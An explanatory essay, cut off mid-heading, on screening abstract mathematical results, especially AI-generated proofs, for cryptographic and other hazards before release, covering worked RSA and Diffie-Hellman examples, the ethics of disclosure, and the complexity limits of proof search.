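# Recognizing hazardous implications of abstract mathematical results before release

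## How abstract mathematics comes to do harm

Some mathematical results are dual use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. A theorem about prime numbers can help protect bank transfers for decades, and a later theorem about primes can let a thief read them, even if neither theorem mentions banks. Mathematicians have mostly thought of their subject as harmless, so the question of whether people or machines can spot such harmful uses before a result is published is fairly new. It is most pressing in cryptography, the study of how to keep messages secret, where a new proof may need little further work to break a system. In weapons design or finance, the path from theorem to harm tends to be longer and less clear, and what holds for cryptography may not hold there.

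### Proofs and the programs that check them

A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved, and a proof is a chain of steps that leads to it from accepted starting points. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, which are whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide. If someone claims to have a complete, finite list of primes, we can multiply them all together and add 1. The new number has a prime factor, and that factor can't be on the list, because dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So the list was incomplete. One step here, that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, needs a small proof of its own. Mathematicians call a statement proved for use in another proof a lemma. A conjecture is a statement that people suspect is true but haven't proved. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes are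 spread among the other numbers, was a conjecture for 167 years, until November 2026.

A theorem prover is a program or AI system that produces proofs, usually in a form a computer can check. Many of these systems write in Lean, a programming language in which proofs spell out every step so that a small trusted program can check each one. If the check succeeds, the conclusion follows, even if no human understands why.

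Checking a proof in Lean has limits. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code and the written paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. A Lean check also tests only whether a proof is correct, so a correct proof of a dangerous result would pass.

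### What encryption takes on trust

In older ciphers, two parties had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. Public-key cryptography removed that need. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. The best-known system is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977. It is simple enough to work through by hand with small primes.

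Alice picks the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get 33. She also works out (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and chooses the numbers 3 and 7 because their product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. She publishes 33 and 3, and keeps the 7 and the two primes secret. To send her the number 4, Bob cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power, takes the remainder on division by 33, and gets 4 back. (This can be checked without a calculator. Since 31 is 2 less than 33, its seventh power leaves the same remainder as (−2)⁷ = −128, and −128 + 132 = 4.) The method works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century without secret messages in mind. It implies that the twentieth power of any number that shares no factor with 33 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 33. Cubing a number and then raising the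 result to the seventh power gives its twenty-first power, which therefore leaves the number Bob started with.

An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31. To recover Alice's 7 she needs the 20, and to get the 20 she needs to factor 33 into 3 and 11. That is easy, but real RSA keys use primes of some 300 digits each, and the security of the system rests on the belief that factoring their product takes too long. Cryptographers call this a hardness assumption, which is an unproved belief that a certain problem is out of practical reach. People have tried hard to factor large numbers and failed, which is decent evidence for the assumption.

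Quantum computers are one reason to worry about that belief. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method by which a large enough quantum computer would factor quickly. Cryptographers have since built replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, and many of them rely on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the tiles on a bathroom floor. If you put a coin down anywhere on the floor, the nearest corner is obvious. In hundreds of dimensions, with an awkwardly described grid, finding the nearest point (the closest vector problem) seems to take far too long. Theorems about lattices can strengthen or weaken the belief that this problem is hard. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, lists ten results that an internal OpenAI model produced in August 2026, one of which shows that even approximate answers to the closest vector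 problem are hard to compute.

### From theorem to harm

Abstract mathematics does harm most directly through an algorithm, a set of steps that a computer can follow. Such an algorithm can threaten Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another public-key method. Two parties agree in public on a prime p and a starting number g. Each picks a secret exponent, raises g to it, and sends the other the remainder after dividing by p. Each then uses the remainder they receive and their own exponent to compute the same secret key. An eavesdropper has to work back from a remainder to the exponent, which is called taking a discrete logarithm. If p = 23 and g = 5, an eavesdropper who sees the remainder 8 can find the exponent 6 in six tries. For large primes, the most efficient general method is the number field sieve, which comes from algebraic number theory, one of the purest fields of mathematics.

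Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the notes to a course at Cambridge, recounts 2015 work by a team of computer security researchers on attacks that use the sieve. Nearly all of the sieve's work depends only on the prime p, so an attacker who does it once can then quickly break every conversation that uses the same prime. Many servers did share the same few primes, because generating a new one takes a few moments and programmers wanted to spare their users the wait. For a 512-bit prime (about 154 digits), the researchers did the groundwork in a little over a week and could then break a key in about 70 seconds. For a 1024-bit prime, widely regarded as safe, they estimated that the groundwork would take 45 million core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), which hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars could complete in under a year. Doing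 this for one widely shared prime would have exposed about a quarter of the servers that ran SSH and about 60% of those that ran IKE, two common protocols.

The researchers suspected that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had done this. Their evidence was circumstantial, consisting of leaked budgets of about the right size and leaked accounts of decrypted traffic. But it was certainly feasible, and the sieve was public. A programming habit that no number theorist had reason to know about turned the sieve into a tool for mass eavesdropping.

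A theorem can also do damage by refuting a hardness assumption, even if it provides no usable method. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers had long taken the hypothesis to be true, and it set a limit on how fast any algorithm could solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times mentions consequences for computational biology and database management but none for ciphers, and no one has yet shown that the disproof causes harm. Müller (2022), in *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education*, imagines a harmful case, a proof that fast factoring is possible. Such a proof would be excellent mathematics by the usual standards, deep and surprising, and it could wreck much of digital security. Even if it showed only that a fast method exists, without supplying it, attackers would have a reason to search for one.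 Müller adds that mathematicians judge work by its depth, technique and beauty, which have nothing to do with its consequences, so an editor who applied those standards conscientiously would accept the paper at once.

Sometimes people are protected not by a hardness assumption but by a vaguer belief that something can't be done, and a theorem can show that it can. The clearest example is a beneficial one. MRI scans used to require patients to lie still inside a metal tube for half an hour or more. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2000s developed compressed sensing, which made scans much shorter by reconstructing an image from far fewer measurements than anyone had thought necessary. The missing data was a nuisance in this case, but if someone had left data out on purpose to protect a person's privacy, a theorem of the same general kind might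 have undone the protection.

Mathematics can also contribute to harm by improving a calculation that somebody already performs. As an undergraduate, Chiodo learned the equation that governs nuclear diffusion and used it to calculate the minimum radius of a bomb; the lecturer did not discuss what such knowledge was for. *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics* describes Devlin's work on intelligence analysis for the NSA and later, for the US Navy, on video from drone flights over enemy territory. Both projects used essentially the same mathematics, part of a general theory of information that Devlin had been pursuing for years. In November 2008, at the height of the banking crisis, the former French prime minister Michel Rocard told *Le Monde* that mathematics professors who taught students to make a killing on the stock market were committing a crime against humanity, "although they don't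 know it". Harris, a mathematician, put the charge on a slide in a lecture at Vassar College. Few would accept Rocard's verdict, but his point about not knowing is hard to dismiss. People can argue forever about how much harm a better model of risk or a better way of summarising video added, because there is no definite moment of failure as there is with a cipher.

### Hardy's comfort

In 1940 the number theorist G. H. Hardy published *A Mathematician's Apology*, a defence of a life spent on pure mathematics. "Real mathematics has no effects on war," Hardy wrote. He said that no one had yet found "any warlike purpose to be served by the theory of numbers or relativity", and thought it very unlikely that anyone would for many years. As Skovsmose sets out the argument in *Hardy’s deep sigh*, real mathematics, such as advanced number theory, has no useful applications, so if one judges actions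 by their consequences, it does no harm and the people who do it are innocent. Hardy accepted that elementary and applied mathematics had uses, but thought little of them. He sourly defined a useful science as one whose development tended to widen inequalities of wealth or to destroy human life. Karaali (2018), in *Doing Math in Jest*, finds that many mathematicians still share the underlying feeling that pure mathematics is clean.

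Hardy's claim failed first in physics. He had also counted quantum mechanics as useless, Müller notes, only a few years before the atomic bombs. The claim held for number theory until the 1970s, when Diffie-Hellman and RSA made prime numbers central to secure communication. MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews, reports that some of Hardy's own results "are now said to be used in cryptography". Cryptography also serves warlike purposes, and the NSA is now the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States.

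Hardy's statement about number theory was defensible given what people knew in 1940, and a committee of experts would probably have endorsed it then. His error was to treat uselessness as a lasting property of a subject. Müller, Chiodo and Franklin (2021) argue in *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* that "pure" and "applied" describe what a person is doing with a piece of mathematics, and that any topic can be either. Borovik (2026), in *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics*, goes to the opposite extreme from Hardy and holds that mathematics was born as "a weapon of subjugation and tyrannic control". That may be good history, but like Hardy's view, it doesn't help someone decide which new theorems to worry about.

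### Neutrality or responsible disclosure

Many mathematicians still think that their subject is ethically neutral and that they should publish what they prove. Critics sometimes underrate this position. In Ernest's *A dialogue on the ethics of mathematics*, the "absolutist" who defends it sensibly begins by separating the ethics of applications from the ethics of mathematics itself. Euler's theorem is as useful to an eavesdropper as to people communicating in secret. The person who proves a theorem usually can't foresee its uses, and it is odd to hold someone to a duty that nobody could carry out. Reuben Hersh, one of the few people writing about ethics in mathematics in 1990, thought that in pure research the ethical component "is very small". Müller and colleagues, who want a code of ethics for the profession, largely agree, because they think the consequences of pure research are usually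 remote and unpredictable.

Openness also has benefits that secrecy destroys. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by a group of mathematicians and other scholars, lists transparent arguments that anyone can verify independently among the values of the discipline. An unpublished proof gets no such scrutiny, and the owners of a weak system can't replace it if they don't know that it is weak. One of Chiodo's own cases supports this point. The NSA knew of a flaw in Microsoft's Windows for more than five years and kept it from Microsoft. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it, criminals used the tool to build the WannaCry ransomware, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. The flaw was in software, so the parallel with a theorem is loose, but secrecy left the hospitals exposed to anyone who got hold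 of the tool.

Chiodo argues that mathematicians have options besides publishing everything and hiding everything. One is responsible disclosure, a computer security practice in which whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it and gives them time to act before publishing. Chiodo suggests that this idea may be quite relevant to number theorists, whose results could break critical ciphers. Mathematicians who do nothing harmful with a result themselves still have no excuse for ignoring "in whose hands they place such capabilities". Müller and colleagues hold that mathematicians ought to share their knowledge widely, but allow that some cryptographic results can't be published immediately.

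The best argument for this view is that the person who discovers a result may be the only one who knows it is dangerous. If a number theorist finds a fast way to factor large numbers, it may be weeks before anyone else knows that RSA is no longer secure. Banks and software makers can't guard against a method they have never heard of, so any warning has to come from her. The usual reply, that responsibility lies with whoever applies the mathematics, therefore fails in her case.

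The choice of whom to warn about a mathematical result can depend on the people involved, even when the mathematics stays the same. In an exercise from the Cambridge course, students learn that Alice and Bob are exchanging encrypted messages and that some mathematics shows how Eve can read them. Asked whom they would tell, the students say Alice and Bob. The lecturer then adds that Eve works for a law enforcement agency that suspects the pair of a crime, and the students want to tell Eve instead. They switch back when they learn that the agency belongs to a country with a questionable human rights record and that Alice and Bob may be political dissidents.

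In *Is there Ethics in Mathematics?*, Kossak (2025) rejects the idea that mathematics raises moral issues that general ethics doesn't already cover. Kossak is far from indifferent to ethics, having studied in Warsaw in the 1970s and learned it by watching mathematicians who later went to prison or into internment for opposing the government. Kossak may be right, but general ethics would surely require the number theorist to warn the banks. Kossak and Chiodo would probably do much the same thing when the danger is obvious, and they disagree mostly about what to teach students.

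Neither view gives much guidance when nobody has seen the danger. Responsible disclosure starts with someone who already knows there is something to disclose. Karaali gives an example of a warning sign that was in print but easy to miss. In 2009 four authors published a model of a zombie epidemic, as a joke with some real mathematics in it, and concluded that only repeated attacks of increasing force would save society. They added that real applications might include diseases with a dormant phase, or "allegiance to political parties". Karaali complains that mathematicians have no idea how others read their work and make little effort to find out, but doesn't want them to stop playing. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* tells mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research "to the best of your abilities" and to withdraw from harmful work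 if necessary, but it doesn't address how good those abilities are.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Until recently, hard theorems took a long time to prove, and at least one person understood each proof. That has changed within a year. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computing. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude, that was about 17 million lines of Lean. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and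 that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, though only 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some AI-derived results are in cryptanalysis, the study of how to defeat cryptographic systems. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) mentions two that Anthropic published in July. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

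A mathematician who spends two years on a proof has plenty of time to notice what else the method could do. When a model produces a proof in three hours, whoever reads the output has to notice this instead, and many of the papers now coming from AI labs are almost impenetrable to human minds, according to Hindustan Times.

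## Defining the hazard: what a theorem makes easier to prove

Anyone screening a prover's output for hazards has to know what counts as a hazard. One way to start is to write a precise target statement, a mathematical claim whose proof would give someone a harmful capability. For example, the claim might be that a certain program, printed in full, factors any 600-digit RSA number within a day on a thousand ordinary processors. Call the target H, the new result P, and the background theory T, meaning the axioms and rules of inference that mathematicians already accept. The screener then needs to specify what relation between P and H should delay a release.

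### Hazard by consequence

Defining P as hazardous when T and P together imply H is useless, because T already proves P. Putting P's own proof in front of any proof of H that cites P gives a proof of H from T alone. Publishing P therefore does not change which statements are provable from T.

The definition therefore classifies all theorems alike: every theorem is hazardous if H follows from the axioms, and none is if it doesn't. In the first case even 1 + 1 = 2 is hazardous, because the axioms and 1 + 1 = 2 together imply H. Philosophers call the underlying mistake logical omniscience, the assumption that whoever accepts some axioms also knows everything that follows from them. Euler is a counterexample, since he knew all the arithmetic that RSA needs but did not come up with RSA.

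### Hazard by effort

Publication changes how much work is left to do. A better definition is that P is hazardous to the extent that it shortens the proof of H or the search for one.

The part about length can be made exact. Let L(H) be the number of symbols in the shortest proof of H from T, and let L(H | P) be the number when the proof may cite P without proving it. The saving is L(H) − L(H | P). Someone who lacks P can always prove P first and then carry on, so

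L(H) ≤ L(P) + L(H | P).

Using a theorem P can shorten another proof by no more than the length of P's own shortest proof. For example, a lemma with a ten-line proof saves at most about ten lines.

The saving in search can be far larger. Suppose that a prover builds proofs one step at a time, with 10 choices at each step. A 12-step proof of H then hides among up to 10¹² candidates, and at a million candidates a second it takes about twelve days to try them all. Now someone publishes a lemma that does the work of six of those steps, so that a single step can cite it. That leaves 7 steps and at most 10⁷ candidates, or ten seconds of searching. The proof is 5 steps shorter and the search is 100,000 times shorter. (Strictly, the lemma is an eleventh choice at every step, which makes it 11⁷ candidates and about twenty seconds.)

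The lemma's proof has six steps, so a searcher who knew to look for it would have found it in one second. But up to a million statements lie six steps from the start, and each has up to a million possible continuations. Trying every statement as a halfway point therefore means searching up to 10¹² possibilities again. Publishing the lemma helps an attacker mainly by showing which statement to aim for. In the toy case, the statement alone would help almost as much as the statement with its proof.

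The lemma helps less if it is published along with many others. With 42 new lemmas and no idea which one matters, the searcher has 52 choices at each of 7 steps, or slightly more than 10¹² candidates, so the lemmas don't help at all. Real searchers don't choose blindly, and the lemma also helps less when they choose well. A prover good enough to consider only 2 choices per step could easily reach H without the original lemma, since it would face only 4,096 candidates. The lemma would reduce that to 128, a factor of 32 instead of 100,000.

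Hazard measured by effort therefore depends not only on P but also on the target, what else is in print and who is searching. An estimate made for last year's provers may be badly wrong for this year's.

### How much one result can save

The ceiling L(P) may offer little reassurance, because L(P) can be very large. For example, Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences out of arithmetic gives a sentence S which states that S has no proof from T shorter than a million symbols. If S did have such a proof, T could verify it and so prove that S is false, which means T would prove both S and its opposite. So as long as T is consistent, S is true and has no short proof. T can still prove S by going through every string of fewer than a million symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of S. But anyone who adds the axiom that T is consistent can prove S in about a page, by repeating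 the argument above that S is true.

In 1936 Gödel announced a much more general result, now known as the speed-up theorem. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, states it for a series of theories, each of which covers sets of the objects in the theory below. Some proofs are shorter in the next theory up, by more than any computable function can bound. For any computable function f, such as f(n) = 10ⁿ, some theorem has a proof of n lines in the higher theory, while its shortest proof in the lower theory takes more than f(n) lines. Gödel never gave a proof, but later logicians supplied several.

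This has two consequences for a screener. First, a theorem proved with strong axioms may be provable from T only by proofs too long for anyone to write down, so there is no practical limit to how much proof length it could save. Second, finding no short harmful proofs in one formal system doesn't rule them out in a stronger one. I would not put too much weight on either, though.

 The standard examples are sentences that logicians built for the purpose, and nobody has produced a cryptographic result that behaves like them.

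### Searching for a harmful proof

Suppose a screener asks whether H follows from T and P by a proof of any length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer every question of this kind. *godels lost letter* (2009) quotes Turing's statement that there can be "no general process for determining whether a given formula" is provable. Logic can describe computers, so for any program, one can write a formula that is provable exactly if the program eventually stops. A method for deciding provability would therefore also decide which programs stop, and Turing had shown that no method does that.

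A machine can list all proofs from T and P in order of length, and it will eventually reach a proof of H if one exists. If none exists, the machine runs forever, so a year without a result doesn't show that H is unprovable. But a screener only needs to know whether H has a proof of at most n symbols, because a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ symbols poses no threat. A machine can always settle that question, since there are only finitely many strings to check, although with 50 symbols to choose from and n = 100 there are about 10¹⁷⁰ of them.

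In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, Buss (1995) proved that this bounded problem is NP-complete, even for propositional logic, which deals only with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, which in this case is the proof itself. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has a fast method.

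People often describe the bounded problem as asking for a proof of at most n steps, and the wording matters. A single line of a proof can hold a formula of any length, so there may be infinitely many candidates with n lines. Buss (1991), in *The undecidability of k-provability*, showed that in one standard system, the sequent calculus, a limit on lines leaves the problem undecidable. The limit has to be on symbols. (The toy prover escapes this because it has only finitely many choices at each step.)

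### The claim that no harmful proof exists

A screener who finds a short proof of H can show it to anyone, but if the search finds nothing, it's much less clear what the screener could show to establish that no short proof exists.

In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a solution to a travelling-salesman problem, a round trip of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer*, anyone with the data could check the route, but researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor, to prove that no shorter route exists. All the extra work went into ruling out shorter routes, and Helsgaun's route stayed the same.

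"No proof of H has fewer than n symbols" is a claim of the same type. Complexity theorists put such claims in a class called coNP, and most believe that coNP differs from NP, which would mean that some true claims of this type have no short certificate. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* explains that the two classes differ exactly if every proof system for propositional logic leaves some truths without short proofs. So if that belief is right, some harmless results will have no short certificate of whatever kind a screening office chooses to require.

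The belief remains unproved. It is stronger than the belief that P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, differs from NP, and that question was still open in early December 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude proved an algebraic counterpart, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes, but this doesn't settle the original question. The stronger belief also doesn't imply that any particular harmless theorem lacks a certificate, and the Swedish tour eventually got one.

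Even a rough estimate of the shortest proof's length is hard to compute in general, though it would be enough to show a screener that the shortest proof of H had dropped from about a billion symbols to about a thousand. Alekhnovich, Buss, Moran and Pitassi proved that the length of the shortest propositional proof is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, a result that *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (2019) cites and builds on. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a factor of 100, for example. Since hazard by effort is a difference between two such lengths, nobody can expect a general formula for computing it.

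*Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* rules out another compromise, accepting a slow search as long as its time stays reasonable compared with the length of the shortest proof. Unless P equals NP, no search can stay within that limit on every input, even for resolution, one of the simplest proof systems. Resolution's only rule infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". For somewhat stronger systems, the known results are less complete, and *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) lists only partial ones.

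### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Gödel considered the bounded problem long before anyone defined NP. In a letter to John von Neumann dated 20 March 1956, he described a machine that takes any formula F and any number n and decides whether F has a proof of n symbols (Gödel, 1956, *The Gödel Letter*). He defined φ(n) as the number of steps that the best such machine needs in the worst case, and asked how fast φ(n) grows.

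Gödel wrote that if the time needed to decide whether a statement has a proof of length n grew only like n or n², a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. One would choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no sense in thinking about the problem further. A screener could use such a machine by giving it the new theorem and the target, setting n beyond the length of any proof an attacker could manage, and releasing the theorem if the machine found no proof.

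Gödel thought it "completely within the realm of possibility" that φ(n) grows so slowly. His only evidence of difficulty was that φ(n) must grow at least in proportion to n, which Buss later proved. The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart (2014) says in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* that one can see it as the first formulation of the P versus NP question.

Buss argues from experience against Gödel's optimism. He holds that discovering mathematics is inherently hard for people and machines, even working together, and that some of that hard work consists of answering questions about proofs of moderate length. He concludes that no machine can answer such questions reliably and fast. The first premise looks weaker now than it did in 2021, when Buss gave the talk, because models have since proved famous conjectures. But in each of those successes the model found a proof. Gödel's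 machine would also have to be right when it found none, and nobody would conclude that the problems these models failed on have no short solution.

A fast version of Gödel's machine would also defeat the purpose of screening, because it would break the ciphers that screeners want to protect. An eavesdropper could use it to check whether some key that starts with 1 turns an intercepted message into readable text. If such a key exists, the key and the decryption form a short proof, so the machine would return an answer quickly. The eavesdropper could then check the second digit, and would have the whole key after a few hundred queries.

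Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Axios (*AI's assault on the impossible*, 2026) that if P equalled NP, almost all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". In complexity theory, a method counts as fast even if its running time grows like n¹⁰⁰, which is too slow to break encryption in practice.

The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 slightly improved the best known running time for searches like Gödel's. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each, and OpenAI and Anthropic both found algorithms faster than it allowed. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extended the gain to every problem that a computer could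 solve by guessing an answer and checking it, including proof search. If the check takes t steps, trying every guess takes about 2ᵗ steps, and the paper's method reduces the exponent to roughly t/√(log t). For a check of a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 2 to the power 224,000 instead of 2 to the power 1,000,000.

It may not be possible to do much better than the new algorithms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that these algorithms do not refute an older, weaker conjecture from 1990. If true, that conjecture rules out any method for 3-SAT that reduces the exponent from n to nᶜ for a fixed c below 1, such as n⁰·⁹⁹.

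### Worst cases and ordinary ones

All these results are about the worst case. To prove that a problem is NP-complete, one shows that its inputs can encode every instance of every problem in NP, however hard, and a few hard inputs are enough to make every general method slow. So the results don't show that a screener with a real theorem and a real target will fail.

Satisfiability, which includes 3-SAT as a special case, is a good reason for optimism. It was the first problem proved NP-complete, yet Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, says in an interview in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that it is "solved all the time in practice" and serves as an engine for verification. The Swedish tour is also an instance of an NP-complete problem, and the researchers solved it.

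Screening may not be as tractable in practice as verification. Verification tools do well partly because engineers design circuits and programs to be understandable, whereas nobody has designed mathematics to make its harmful consequences easy to find. But no adversary has designed the screener's questions to be as hard as possible, and we can learn how hard they usually are only by running searches on real results. If the usual beliefs hold, the theorems rule out a method that is both fast and always right. Screeners can manage without one, as doctors manage without a perfect test, but they have to find out how often their imperfect method misses.

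Narrower claims of harmlessness can also be checked, as with the new 3-SAT algorithms. Breaking a cipher can be written as a satisfiability problem, so one of the first things Williams asked OpenAI was whether the result affected encryption. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, the company had checked and was reasonably confident that it didn't.

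Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. In the most favourable case, after several improvements, it must have about 2⁴²⁰ conditions. By comparison, the observable universe has some 2²⁶⁶ atoms, and factoring an RSA number takes only millions of conditions. For 3-SAT in general, the figure was 2 to the power 8.6 billion. Majdoddin then proved, in a simplified model of the costs, that no algorithm on the same grid-like plan can beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. This guarantee covers only one family of methods, which does not include OpenAI's algorithm. Williams told AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the disproof, though theoretical, could make much more efficient computing possible in many settings.

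### What a formal target leaves out

So far we have taken H as given. It is awkward to write down, because the most natural versions are either too weak or too strong.

The statement that some program factors a particular bank's RSA number in under a second is trivially true, because one such program just prints the two primes. The bank is safe because nobody knows which program that is. A useful target must therefore name the program, but it shouldn't require it to break every key. A program that breaks one key in a thousand would be a disaster for a bank, even if it provably fails on the other 999.

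The target also needs numbers from outside mathematics. Anthropic's lattice paper of 30 November 2026 gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind two post-quantum standards. According to the company's statement, which thezvi reproduces in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the algorithm is faster than earlier methods only at key sizes much larger than anyone uses, and it is dramatically slower at the sizes in use. A screener whose target was "a faster algorithm for these lattice problems" would still have flagged it. Whether a theorem like this does harm depends on the key lengths a standards committee picked.

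The hazard can also depend on facts that are even less mathematical, such as the shared primes that made the number field sieve so dangerous. One could add "many servers share this prime" to T as an axiom, but nobody has a complete list of the facts that matter, which also include the price of processors. Experts told Axios that many organisations don't know which cryptographic algorithms they are using. A proof that H doesn't follow from T would only be as reliable as T's description of the world.

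### Two proofs of one theorem

The definition has treated P as a statement, but for some results the harm is all in the proof. The RSA example with the number 33 shows this on a small scale. Here are two proofs that 33 is not prime.

The first is that 33 = 3 × 11.

The second uses a theorem of Fermat's, which implies that if 33 were prime, 2³² would leave a remainder of 1 on division by 33. Since 2⁵ = 32 is one less than 33, 2¹⁰ leaves the same remainder as (−1)², which is 1. Therefore 2³⁰ also leaves 1 and 2³² leaves 4, so 33 is not prime.

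Both proofs are correct and prove the same theorem, but anyone who reads the first can work out Alice's secret key, while the second doesn't help them find it. For a real RSA number of 600 digits, a proof of the first kind would let an attacker break the key. A laptop can run the second kind in well under a second, and an attacker would learn from it only what everybody already knew.

An existence proof is constructive if it supplies the thing it proves to exist, or a method for finding it, and non-constructive if it doesn't. For example, a hash function such as SHA-256 condenses a message of any length into 256 bits, which software uses as a fingerprint of the message. There are more possible messages than fingerprints, so two different messages must share one. This non-constructive proof is harmless because it doesn't identify two such messages. An actual pair could let someone replace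 a harmless file with a harmful one that has the same fingerprint, but nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256.

Theorems about algorithms can have the same gap. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in its original form, would be false if for every constant c > 0, however small, some algorithm solved 3-SAT in about 2ᶜⁿ steps. One could prove this for each c separately without giving a procedure that takes c and produces the algorithm. The proofs of October 2026 did give explicit algorithms, but a disproof didn't require them.

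One obstacle to letting non-constructive proofs skip screening is a procedure Leonid Levin described in 1973. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks their outputs, which for factoring only takes multiplication. If a fast factoring program exists, Levin's procedure will eventually find it and will be slower only by a constant factor. A proof that fast factoring is possible, like the one Müller imagined, therefore always comes with a method of sorts. But the method is not a practical threat, because the constant roughly doubles with each extra bit in the unknown program. For a program 1,000 bits long, about a line and a half of text, the procedure would be slower by a factor of around 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

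The more practical obstacle is that a proof can contain a method without stating it explicitly. Logicians can use proof mining to extract algorithms and numerical bounds from proofs that seem to contain none. A screener who sees no method in a proof therefore has only limited evidence that none can be extracted.

For these reasons it makes more sense to assess the whole release than the theorem alone. P should stand for everything that would be released, including the proof, its lemmas and any code. The question is then how much P reduces the work of reaching H.

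### Attacks without proofs

No adjustment to P can close one remaining gap, which is that a thief doesn't need a proof that a method works. If a program prints two primes whose product is the bank's number, the key is broken, whether or not anyone can explain why the program succeeded. For example, the usual estimate of the number field sieve's running time rests on unproved assumptions about how often certain numbers have only small factors, but security researchers in 2015 could still use the sieve to break 512-bit keys.

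An attacker can also use a statement before anyone has proved it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) opens with a passage from 1859 in which Riemann, after a few failed attempts at a proof, set the search aside as "dispensable for the immediate objective of my investigation". In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for primes that is certain to be right if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Anyone could run the test immediately, and the proof of that generalised form in November 2026 didn't make it faster. Similarly, when a theorem has been a widely believed conjecture for decades, attackers may already have been able to do most of what it makes possible, and withholding the proof would protect little. A proof may still contain new techniques, which is another reason to look at the whole release.

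A result can also look dangerous but have no practical use to an attacker. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that Google published a new factoring algorithm in late November 2026, and that Aaronson called it an important theoretical result with no practical use for breaking encryption. Judged by its statement alone, a faster way to factor is about as alarming as any theorem a number theorist could submit. To catch the next sieve and let papers like Google's through, a screener has to include harmful programs as well as harmful theorems among the targets, and accept a successful run on test keys as evidence where there is no proof.

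## Filtering a theorem prover's output by subject

A screener who receives thousands of proofs can give each one little of the time and expertise needed to work out how much it would help an attacker. The least demanding alternative is a subject filter, a rule that blocks or flags a result because of the field or problem it concerns. Such a filter might hold back everything about factoring whole numbers and let a paper on knots through unread.

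### The register

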